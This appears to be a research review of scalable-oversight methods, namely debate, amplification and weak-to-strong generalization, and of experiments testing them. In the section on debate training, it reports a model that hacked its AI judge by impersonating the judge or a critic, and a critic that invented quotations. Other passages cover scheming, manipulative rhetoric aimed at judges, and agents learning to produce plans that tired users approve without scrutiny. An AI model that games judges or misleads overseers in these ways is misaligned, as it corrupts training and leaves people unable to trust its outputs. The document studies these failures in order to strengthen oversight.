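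Leike and colleagues describe building up the help in stages, a method they call recursive reward modelling. Developers train a first set of assistants on narrow tasks that people can judge, use them to help people judge a more capable assistant, and repeat. In one example, the more capable assistant writes a fantasy novel. Nobody has time to read every draft, so helpers summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. For the shift manager's question, one helper might list every payment that depends on her employment, and another might check each against her contract. If mistakes stay small at every stage, people's trust in the first helpers carries over to the last, much as in a proof by induction.

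Google DeepMind calls this general approach amplified oversight. Its *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which AI systems debate the best design for a carbon-capture technology and human scientists pick the most promising one, which they might not have been able to develop unaided. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still point to that paper as the best account of their team's overall vision.

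People have to stay involved, on this view, because the whole process already rests on them. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (May 2026), note that developers use human judgements to select training data, to learn what people prefer, to audit models and to oversee them at work. They therefore see the central challenge as amplifying human supervision so that it stays reliable as AI moves beyond what unaided people know. They list five bottlenecks, and a rater who had to mark advice to the shift manager would run into all of them:

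- **Biased and context-sensitive judgement.** The rater's opinion of an answer may depend on which other answer is next to it.
- **Plural and contested values.** Raters will disagree about how much strain on her heart a house is worth.
- **Limited attention and throughput.** Each rater has a few minutes and a long queue.
- **Limited counterfactual reasoning.** It is hard to imagine how her life would go if she stayed.
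- **Expertise-limited verification.** Few raters know employment law, let alone cardiology as well.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants researchers to study such errors because they are systematic. In its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, it asks how to design evaluations that reduce them. If psychologists know which way people's judgement leans, developers may be able to correct for it, which is part of the reason for optimism.

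The researchers who proposed these methods stated their own doubts about them. Irving and colleagues worry that judges may believe whatever they want to hear, and that some arguments rely on concepts the judge does not have. They regard whether people are good enough judges as an empirical question, and they care about how the method fails: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." Leike and colleagues don't know whether small mistakes in the early helpers grow into large ones later. They also warn that when people split up the evaluation, the parts must cover everything, because training won't correct a point that nobody checks, as with the rubric that omits sick pay.

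Irving and colleagues raise what is probably the most serious worry for judgement tasks, that debate may not weigh evidence well. A debate follows a single line of argument down to a point that the judge can settle, but many judgements depend on several lines at once. Advice to the shift manager could be wrong even though each sentence in it is true, because the assistant gave the mortgage too much weight and her heart too little. Irving and colleagues suggest that one side state its overall summary and let the other attack any part of it. They say this works perfectly when the considerations simply add up, but may not work otherwise. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make the related point that neither debate nor recursive reward modelling has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same error. Three helpers built on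 one model may all overlook the sick pay, and a judge who counts them as three independent opinions will be far too confident.

### People need not judge everything

The argument for generalization starts from the same difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues write about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Most of their examples come from AI research. Because raters' approval is a poor guide on such tasks, developers can try to improve the supervision, or train the model on easier tasks and rely on it to apply what it has learned to the harder ones.

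Supervision could keep up if the model already knows most of what it needs. In 2023, Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising more capable AI. They reasoned that the supervisor only has to get the stronger model to use abilities it already has, not teach it how to do the task. Leike and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2018 that an AI that is effective at a wide range of real tasks may have had to learn about fairness, cooperation and what other people are thinking. Those concepts are close to what users want from it, so people might need to give much less feedback to explain their goals.

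In the shift manager's case, the idea is that a model that has read thousands of accounts of people leaving their jobs has presumably learned what they later regretted. The raters don't need to know about sick pay, because they could reward the model for telling people what they would lose in simpler decisions, such as whether to cancel an insurance policy. If the model learns to do this in general, it will look for losses in her case too and find one that the raters would have missed. Raters who mark only what they understand should also make fewer one-sided mistakes.

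AI can also do a growing share of the research on alignment, which means making AI act as people intend. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe in order to criticize, each generation of AI agents works with people to align the next one and estimates how likely the next one is to be safe. If each step up in ability is small, the current agents should be capable enough for the work, and the research workforce improves along with the models it studies. Some of this has begun. Bowkis and colleagues cite Wen, Leike and colleagues (2026) as an example of agents working to improve an alignment metric. Leike also led the 2018 work on recursive reward modelling, and so has worked on both approaches.

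The computer scientist Boaz Barak sees some encouraging signs. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that AI has arguably passed the level at which reliable human supervision could secure safety, yet developers can still improve alignment, which might instead have levelled off as RLHF stopped producing gains. He connects this to the lack of very significant scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) or collusion in today's models, which lets developers use models to monitor other models. He calls this perhaps the most important good news on AI safety so far.

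Barak thinks alignment is improving, but too slowly for the rising stakes, and that developers have not fully dealt with dishonesty or with models that exploit flaws in how they are scored. He also rejects the idea that AI can take over alignment work now. He expects progress to take many rounds of experiments in which AI assists, while companies keep using AI where more is at stake. If models did start to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because models already know a good deal about their situation.

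The graphs show Barak's intuitions, not data, as the title indicates. The argument also depends on how one measures alignment. One of his measures is whether models comply with their developer's written specification, which is fairly easy to check in ordinary cases. A model could improve on that measure every year without giving better advice on questions like the shift manager's, for which nobody has a good measure. His observation therefore supports the claim that alignment can improve without close human supervision more strongly than the claim that it improves where human judgement fails.

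Bowkis and colleagues object that developers have to predict how a model will generalize, since they cannot directly evaluate its performance on the hard tasks. They also expect the mistakes that remain to be unusually hard to find, and not only because training on approval leaves the ones that raters miss:

- AI makes mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them.
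- Agents that share training data and methods are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence.
- Some arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

Most sciences can tolerate errors like these because later work corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium thought to carry light, but physicists abandoned the idea after experiments and the theory of relativity undermined it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in alignment research may not be corrected in time, because developers who wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake. An assistant that gives mediocre career advice is much less dangerous, but its errors are also slow to be corrected.

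Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the field has put too little work into making AI better at conceptual tasks that are extremely hard to check. This matters for the plan to automate research. Agents can run experiments and improve scores, and people can check much of that work. But agents could become very good at it without becoming reliable on the conceptual question of whether the scores mean that a model is safe.

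### Human oversight weakens by default

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), now a standard reference, argues that the more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to AI agents and sum up the result as "oversight degrades the overseer".

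They argue that an overseer needs attention, an up-to-date understanding of what the agent is doing, and skill at the task itself, and that agents make all three harder to maintain. Agents produce plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can review them. They ask for permission so often that people stop reading what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. They also do the work that would have kept the person's skill alive. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may at some point lose the ability to sense what a contract has left out. On this view, a better assistant makes the problem worse because people delegate more to it and practise less.

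Mitchell and colleagues add that weak oversight could feed back into training:

1. A tired user approves an agent's plan without examining it.
2. The developer treats the approval as a sign of success and trains on it.
3. The agent learns to write plans that are easy to approve, with confident summaries and little detail.
4. The next user has less to examine and approves even faster.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers measure approval but want careful scrutiny. It would also affect the other two approaches, since they too start from people's judgements.

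Mitchell and colleagues propose treating the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's capabilities. Developers could have users write down their own view before they see the AI's, which keeps them from anchoring on its answer. They could also make the agent stop before consequential steps and offer alternatives as well as an approve button. Organizations that use agents could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotate staff, enforce breaks, and have people regularly do the task without AI. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some of these measures have drawbacks. Tracking how long someone spends on each review is a form of workplace surveillance, and early evidence suggests that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

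This programme fits a company better than it fits the shift manager. She could write down what she means to do before she asks, and her agent could refuse to send a resignation letter until the next morning. But nobody will rotate her or plant errors to test her. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that whoever oversees an output should not benefit from its approval, but someone asking for advice about her own life always does both.

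Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This reply is stronger for Muse or Dots than for an assistant that only answers questions. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They respond that explanations help only people who still have the attention and skill to use them. The third is that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has shown this will happen, and that training on the ratings of worn-out overseers may reward the behaviour that wears them out.

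Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, are less pessimistic, but they expect a lot from anyone who claims to oversee an AI. Their framework came out of a 2025 Dagstuhl seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks, and judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The easiest way to achieve this is to take over when the system fails. It is harder to detect its errors, and hardest to rely on it so well that person and AI together outperform either alone. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

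On this definition, overseers need an assigned role, training and an organization behind them. The shift manager has none of these when she reads the assistant's answer, so her reading should not count as the safeguard. Gaube and colleagues also describe slower kinds of oversight, in which developers watch for patterns across many cases and compliance officers enforce the rules. Most of the oversight of a consumer assistant would seem to fall to these two groups. A developer could notice that the assistant often leaves out sick pay, a pattern no single user could see.

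### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems in order to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, override or disregard it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists recruitment, education, migration and biometric identification among the areas where such systems occur. If an employer used a language model to rank applicants for the shift manager's job, Article 14 would cover the ranking system. The company that built that system would be responsible for compliance, even if another company had made the model. A chat assistant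 that privately advises the shift manager on whether to leave her job does not obviously belong in any of those areas.

Even where it applies, awareness of automation bias may not achieve much. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks describe what overseers should be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can. For example, a recruiter with 200 applications to get through by Friday may not have time to check the assistant's judgements carefully, even after reading a warning about automation bias.

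### Where the views fit together

These views conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different people. The views on assisted judgement and generalization are mainly about how a developer trains the assistant, while the view that oversight weakens is mainly about the people who use it. A developer could therefore train an excellent assistant while its users lost the ability to notice its remaining mistakes.

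The two approaches to training also depend on each other. A helper that points out flaws is a model too, and it has to generalize to questions its trainers could not judge. To generalize well, a model needs well-judged examples to learn from, and its trainers need some hard cases with trustworthy verdicts to check whether it has. Assisted judges could supply both. The positions are hardly rival camps, since Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the debate proposal, the paper on amplifying human judgement and the warning about automated research.

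Measures that protect the overseer would also help in training. A rater could record a verdict before reading an AI's criticism of the answer, just as the shift manager could write down her plan. Mitchell and colleagues accept that preference-based training can be part of an oversight system, as long as someone checks the approvals against an independent measure of how good the oversight was.

The three views lead to different decisions when nobody can judge a certain kind of answer well. Someone who believes in assisted judgement would want better helpers before relying on the assistant for such answers. Someone who believes in generalization might rely on it if it did well on similar questions that people can judge. Someone worried about weakening oversight would restrict what the assistant may do, for example by letting the shift manager's agent draft her resignation but not send it.

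Whether assisted judgement can work depends largely on whether people use an AI's criticism to think harder or simply adopt it. If they adopt it, the AI makes the judgement and the person only approves it. Whether the AI helpers share the assistant's blind spots matters just as much, because neither a debate nor a new generation of models will reveal blind spots they all share.

These are questions of fact, and researchers have run experiments on many of them. The table shows what someone who holds each view should expect to find. Some entries are inferences from the arguments, because the authors did not address every question.

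| Question | Assisted judgement | Generalization | Weakening oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a weaker judge find the truth when AI systems argue or criticise? | Yes, because false answers have weak points that an opponent can expose | Perhaps, but training should not depend on it | Only while the judge has the attention and skill to follow |
| Do people helped by AI still catch its mistakes? | Yes, and together they catch more than either does alone | No firm prediction | Less and less, because they start to defer |
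| Does training on what people can check carry over to what they cannot? | Not reliably enough to do without judges | Yes, for the most part | Perhaps, but the flaws in people's ratings carry over too |
| Does the shortfall in supervision grow as the assistant improves? | No, if the helpers improve with it | No, if each generation helps to align the next | Yes, unless developers redesign the work around the overseer |
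| Do users trust the assistant when it is right and only then? | They can, if it shows them what to check | No firm prediction, but it matters less if the assistant is rarely wrong | No, they trust it too much, especially when it is fluent and usually right |
| Does using the assistant weaken the skills that checking needs? | Possibly, but AI help makes up for some of the loss | Possibly, but people need to check less | Yes, unless they keep practising without it |

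## Can a weaker judge find the truth when AI systems argue or criticise?

A rater who knows neither employment law nor cardiology can't assess all of the assistant's advice to the shift manager, but could probably settle one small point in it. Assisted judgement depends on narrowing the whole answer down to such a point. Researchers have proposed several procedures for this, and most of the experiments test two of them, criticism and debate, on tasks with known answers.

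### How the procedures work

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person splits a hard question up, and copies of the model answer the parts:

1. The person takes a question, such as whether the shift manager should resign, and asks the model smaller ones: which payments would stop, what night work does to her heart, how long her savings would cover the mortgage.
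2. Separate copies of the model answer these, and the person combines the answers.
3. The developer trains the model to give the combined answer directly, without the splitting.
4. The improved model can now answer harder sub-questions, and the person starts again.

At first the model's answers are useless and the person does all the work. After that, a person helped by several copies of the model should always do slightly better than one copy alone, so the model has better answers to learn from. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

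Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned them almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program, not a person, split the questions, so the results don't show whether people can split real ones. "Should she resign?" looks hard to split because how much the mortgage matters depends on how ill she is likely to become.

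Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in the same year. It also builds up help in stages, but the helpers assist people in rating answers instead of supplying parts of them. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) write in the survey *AI Alignment* that this could fail if the feedback is inaccurate or if people don't notice that a reward model or an assistant is behaving deceptively.

Criticism is simpler than debate. One model answers, a critic looks for faults, and the judge sees the answer and the critique. Elasky and colleagues report that in experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), critiques written by models helped people spot flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics also reported flaws that weren't there. Larger models were better critics, but their answers were also harder to criticise.

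Debate turns criticism into a game. In the version that Irving and colleagues described in 2018, it runs as follows:

1. Two debaters see a question, and each commits to an answer. They may choose the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most useful true information.
4. The developer trains both debaters, usually copies of one model, to win.

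The judge's verdict alone determines each debater's reward. If the judge favours one debater with probability p, that debater's expected reward is p and its opponent's is 1 − p, so one can gain only if the other loses. The debates are for training, and the finished assistant can answer without debating.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge decides. Consultancy is close to how people ordinarily use an assistant, as when the shift manager judges a single well-argued reply.

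### A debate over one figure

Suppose the assistant tells the shift manager that resigning would cost her £6,000 in the first year, and an opponent says this is too low. A rater can't check a year of wages, tax and benefits in ten minutes, so the opponent makes the assistant break the figure down. The assistant puts £4,500 of the loss in months 1 to 6 and £1,500 in months 7 to 12. The opponent disputes the first half. The assistant splits this into £2,200 for months 1 to 3 and £2,300 for months 4 to 6, and the opponent disputes months 1 to 3. Two more steps bring them to month 3, where the assistant claims a loss of £700. The opponent replies that the employer pays an annual bonus that month, but only to people still on the payroll. It quotes the clause, so the rater only has to read one sentence of the contract.

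Each step halves the disputed period, so four steps are enough for 12 months and nine for the 360 months of a 30-year mortgage. If the total is wrong, at least one of its two halves must be wrong too, so an assistant that lies about the total has to lie again at every step until the lie is small enough to check.

Irving and colleagues make the point mathematically by replacing the judge with a procedure H that can only do short calculations. With one advocate, H can settle any question whose answer has a short proof. With a claim and a reply, it can settle questions of the form

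∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that for question q there is a claim x that H accepts whatever reply y the opponent makes. With enough alternating steps, H can settle anything in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never errs on the final small point.

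Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw six pixels of each image and identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The dishonest program had to commit to one false answer in advance. Without that rule, the honest program won 74.4% of the time. Both programs could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them, much as the opponent in the resignation debate could quote the contract but not rewrite it.

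The shift manager's losses can be split in half because they add up, but there is no similar way to split the question of whether less strain on her heart is worth a smaller house. For arguments that combine several weak reasons, Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters state how confident they are in each reason, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater has overstated it. They expect people to find such arguments hard to judge and want experiments before anyone relies on them.

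### Faults that neither side can find

The halving also worked because the opponent knew which half was wrong. Suppose a debater defends staying in the job with a 30-year forecast built from 100 assumptions about pay, interest rates and health. The conclusion is wrong, but neither debater can tell which assumption is wrong. The honest opponent can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same of any sound argument. This is called the obfuscated-arguments problem: a dishonest debater can construct such a case fairly easily, but finding its flaw may be practically impossible.

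Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed an answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim.

The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. If it gives each of the 100 assumptions a 99% chance of being right, and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

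0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the forecast doesn't establish its conclusion. The prover could object only by showing that a particular estimate is wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

Under this procedure an honest debater can win with about as much computing as a dishonest one, provided that the conclusion is stable, meaning that it doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. The forecast isn't stable, because if each assumption were 99.9% likely, the chance that all of them hold would be 90%. An honest prover therefore has to find an argument that still works despite small errors. Advice that rests on a few solid reasons may well meet this requirement, but some true conclusions may have no such argument. The result is a theorem about idealized debaters, and experiments so far provide little evidence about it. Elasky and colleagues note that the obfuscation problem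 does not directly apply to the short exchanges they tested.

### The early experiments hid something from the judge

The first tests of debate in language gave mixed results (reviewed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two rounds did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with skilled human debaters, who could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judges. They found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and that judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive.

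Later in 2024, a Google DeepMind team let the judge see everything the debaters saw, and most of debate's advantage disappeared. In some cases judges did worse after a debate than when they answered alone. Much of the earlier gain probably came from the quotations. Quotations are still useful to a rater who has not read the shift manager's contract, but the earlier gain doesn't show that debate helps someone who has all the facts and can't weigh them.

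Some early comparisons also made consultancy look worse than it was. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in one comparison believed the consultant about 90% of the time, whatever it argued for. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a better calibrated judge and trained the debaters to win. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points with debate, the only method that gave a significant improvement.

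### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues (May 2026) hid nothing from the judge. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debate condition, a critic built on the same model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, and the researchers could check the solution automatically.

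They scored the judge with macro-F1. F1 combines how often a verdict is right when the judge gives it with how many of the cases that deserve that verdict the judge identifies. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect", so a judge that accepts every solution scores badly even if most solutions are right. The table shows the change from consultancy to debate, and how often the judge worked through the problem for itself when it reached a correct verdict.

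| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
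| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized what it had been told. Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were always present or absent together, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone.

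These results weaken the first premise of assisted judgement, that people can evaluate answers they could not have produced. In all five pairs the debater model was better at checking solutions than at finding them, but debate failed in two. The critic's advantage over the judge in checking solutions predicted whether debate succeeded.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Without the rebuttals, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairs. A second consultant, which uses about as much computing as a critic, did not close the gap on the programming tasks. The criticism mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions, reducing these false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points. For the shift manager's advice, this would suggest a routine that needs fairly few resources, in which one independent critic looks for what the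 answer missed and the rater checks that point.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask less of the judge by having two models that disagree first try to resolve the disagreement themselves. The models read each other's arguments, look for the source of their disagreement, and then keep their own answer or adopt the other's. On expert-level questions where at least one model started with the right answer, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time after this procedure. After an ordinary debate they were right 49.2% of the time, no better than choosing between the two answers at random.

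Their own analysis shows where the improvement comes from. If the judge simply accepts whatever the two models agree on, its accuracy is roughly

P(both end up right) + q × P(they still disagree)

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. Suppose the models settle on the right answer 45% of the time and on the wrong one 20% of the time, and the judge flips a coin in the remaining 35% of cases. Accuracy would be 45 + 17.5 = 62.5%, and the judge would have contributed nothing. This may be a good way to get answers from models that are trying to be right, which Jiang and colleagues assume. They acknowledge that a dishonest model would defeat their procedure much as it would defeat debate. It is a poor way to find out whether a model is honest, because the judge has little to do once the models agree.

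### How people judge debates

Carro and colleagues (October 2026) ran the largest of the recent experiments with human participants. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

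People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant change. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident. This is worrying because ordinary assistants, like the consultant, give one side of a question in a persuasive tone.

The improvement could be partly due to chance. The 507 participants were split across five conditions, and the percentages correspond to 92 people in the debate group, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. This group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise could come from people guessing again. After the exchange, the debate group was about 9 percentage points ahead of the consultancy group, but groups of this size would differ that much by chance about one time in four.

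Combining people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped the participants and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%. In a separate condition, people who discussed the debate in a live group did no better afterwards. Across the debate and discussion groups, accuracy was 61.3% overall, but 74.0% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could therefore train a model only on verdicts the raters were sure of, though the model would then learn nothing from the questions they found hard.

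AI judges gained much less. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (just short of statistical significance) and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think the stronger judges already knew most of the facts and had little to learn from debate.

They also instructed some AI judges to start from a true general belief and others from a false one, then had them confer in panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was the only one with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, lone judges were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to give up a right one. This supports the concern that copies of one model are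 poor checks on each other.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway people in a debate. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, they took four detective stories with known solutions and had one AI accuse the culprit and another an innocent suspect, over six turns. They then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four devices:

- **Anchoring** keeps returning to whatever the judge heard first.
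- **Fallacies** use faulty logic that is easy to overlook.
- **Jargon** makes ordinary points sound technical.
- **Verbosity** adds length and an extra supporting reason.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). That side would win about 59% of otherwise even debates, whether or not it was telling the truth. Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant on its own.

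Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the 8.6 points apply to those selected tricks and not to rhetoric in general. Nobody judged the stories without a debate, so the study can't show whether debate helped or harmed accuracy overall. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, and with only four stories, the difference may be due to two of them being easier.

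Only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulated side, and they were less likely than the others to choose it (48% against 63%). Among people who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This doesn't prove that pointing judges towards the evidence would help, because more careful people may have been more likely both to focus on it and to judge correctly. But it would be easy to try, for instance by asking a rater to note which document supports each claim about the shift manager's contract.

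### Rewarding a model for winning

All these results concern single verdicts, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. Thousands of rounds of training give a model far more opportunity to learn which misleading arguments a judge will accept.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts replace human ratings. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic and argued that the solution was wrong before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the model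 earned a reward of 0.75 as solver and 0.25 as critic. Neither version used the correct answers in training, but the researchers had them and could check what the model was learning against them.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to hack the judge. Its reward went on rising while its accuracy fell. It added remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, these tricks did not take hold and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6%. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

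(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the extra two points. On a task with no answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit criticisms to 150 words, and they think judge hacking is the likely default without such limits. They admit that a short limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error. In some runs they told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because it was rewarded only for defeating the solver. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Allowing the solver a rebuttal restored much of the lost accuracy, although the stronger judge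 had not needed one.

According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) found less protection in a similar experiment, where the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's model could already solve most of the problems before training, and think this is why the team artificially weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. Kenton's team used harder problems and more capable models in their own experiment.

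In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training with less compute by generating 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and selecting those the judge liked best. On programming problems, stricter selection produced solutions that the judge preferred but that were wrong more often. Adding a critic removed this effect on both programming problems and formal proofs. Also selecting the most damaging criticisms made no detectable difference, which fits Elasky's finding that the first independent critique provides most of the benefit. With so few problems, though, the group could easily have missed a small effect.

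### Why the results differ

Most of these results fit the rule that a debate helps when it gives judges information they lack and can check. The early debaters could quote from a hidden text, and Elasky's critics could offer an input on which a program failed. Carro's human judges didn't know the subject, while the stronger AI judges mostly did. The rule also explains why a second consultant adds so little, since it brings more advocacy but no independent check.

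Gaps in the judge's knowledge don't fully explain when debate helps. GPT-5.2 improved even though it already knew most of the answers. Gemma lacked much of the knowledge it needed but did far worse after a debate, presumably because it could not follow the arguments well enough to test them. Carro's human participants had no sources to consult, so they must have relied on which side sounded more consistent, and about 42% of them were still wrong afterwards. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge, but the human participants improved even though they were probably further behind the debaters than any AI judge was.

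The two October studies with people measured different things, so their results can both be right. Debate can raise average accuracy and still favour whichever side uses more effective rhetoric. Liu and colleagues let only one side use rhetorical tricks at a time. In training, both debaters would learn them, which might cancel out part of the advantage. Kenton's experiment suggests that the advantage doesn't cancel out by itself, since the critic won by being long-winded until the researchers prevented it.

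The evidence therefore gives some support to assisted judgement, but only under conditions that its early advocates left open. It also gives some support to the view that oversight weakens. Elasky's weaker judges did less of their own checking after a critic had given its assessment, as people who hold that view expect of tired humans. These judges were models, which do not get tired, so fatigue can't be the only reason a judge stops checking.

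### An experiment on advice

The judges in these studies had to identify a digit, a passage's meaning, a working program, a true statement, a culprit or a number. The researchers knew the correct answer every time, so they could measure accuracy. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that come somewhat closer to advice. Rahman and colleagues used controversial claims, but these still had correct answers. An earlier study by Carro's team used subjective questions and found, as its title says, that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. That finding doesn't show whether the judges decided well. Kenton and colleagues warn that flattering or merely plausible arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones when no fact can settle the matter.

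In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested choosing a subject on which people are known to be biased when they judge alone, and testing whether longer debates reduce the bias. For advice, researchers could plant the faults themselves. A doctor, a lawyer and a mortgage adviser would spend several hours on a case like the shift manager's, ask her what she wants, and agree on a sound answer. The researchers would then make three kinds of faulty copies. One would contain a false statement about the notice period, another would leave out the sick pay, and the third would contain only true sentences, but its recommendation would treat her heart as a minor matter although she had said it mattered most.

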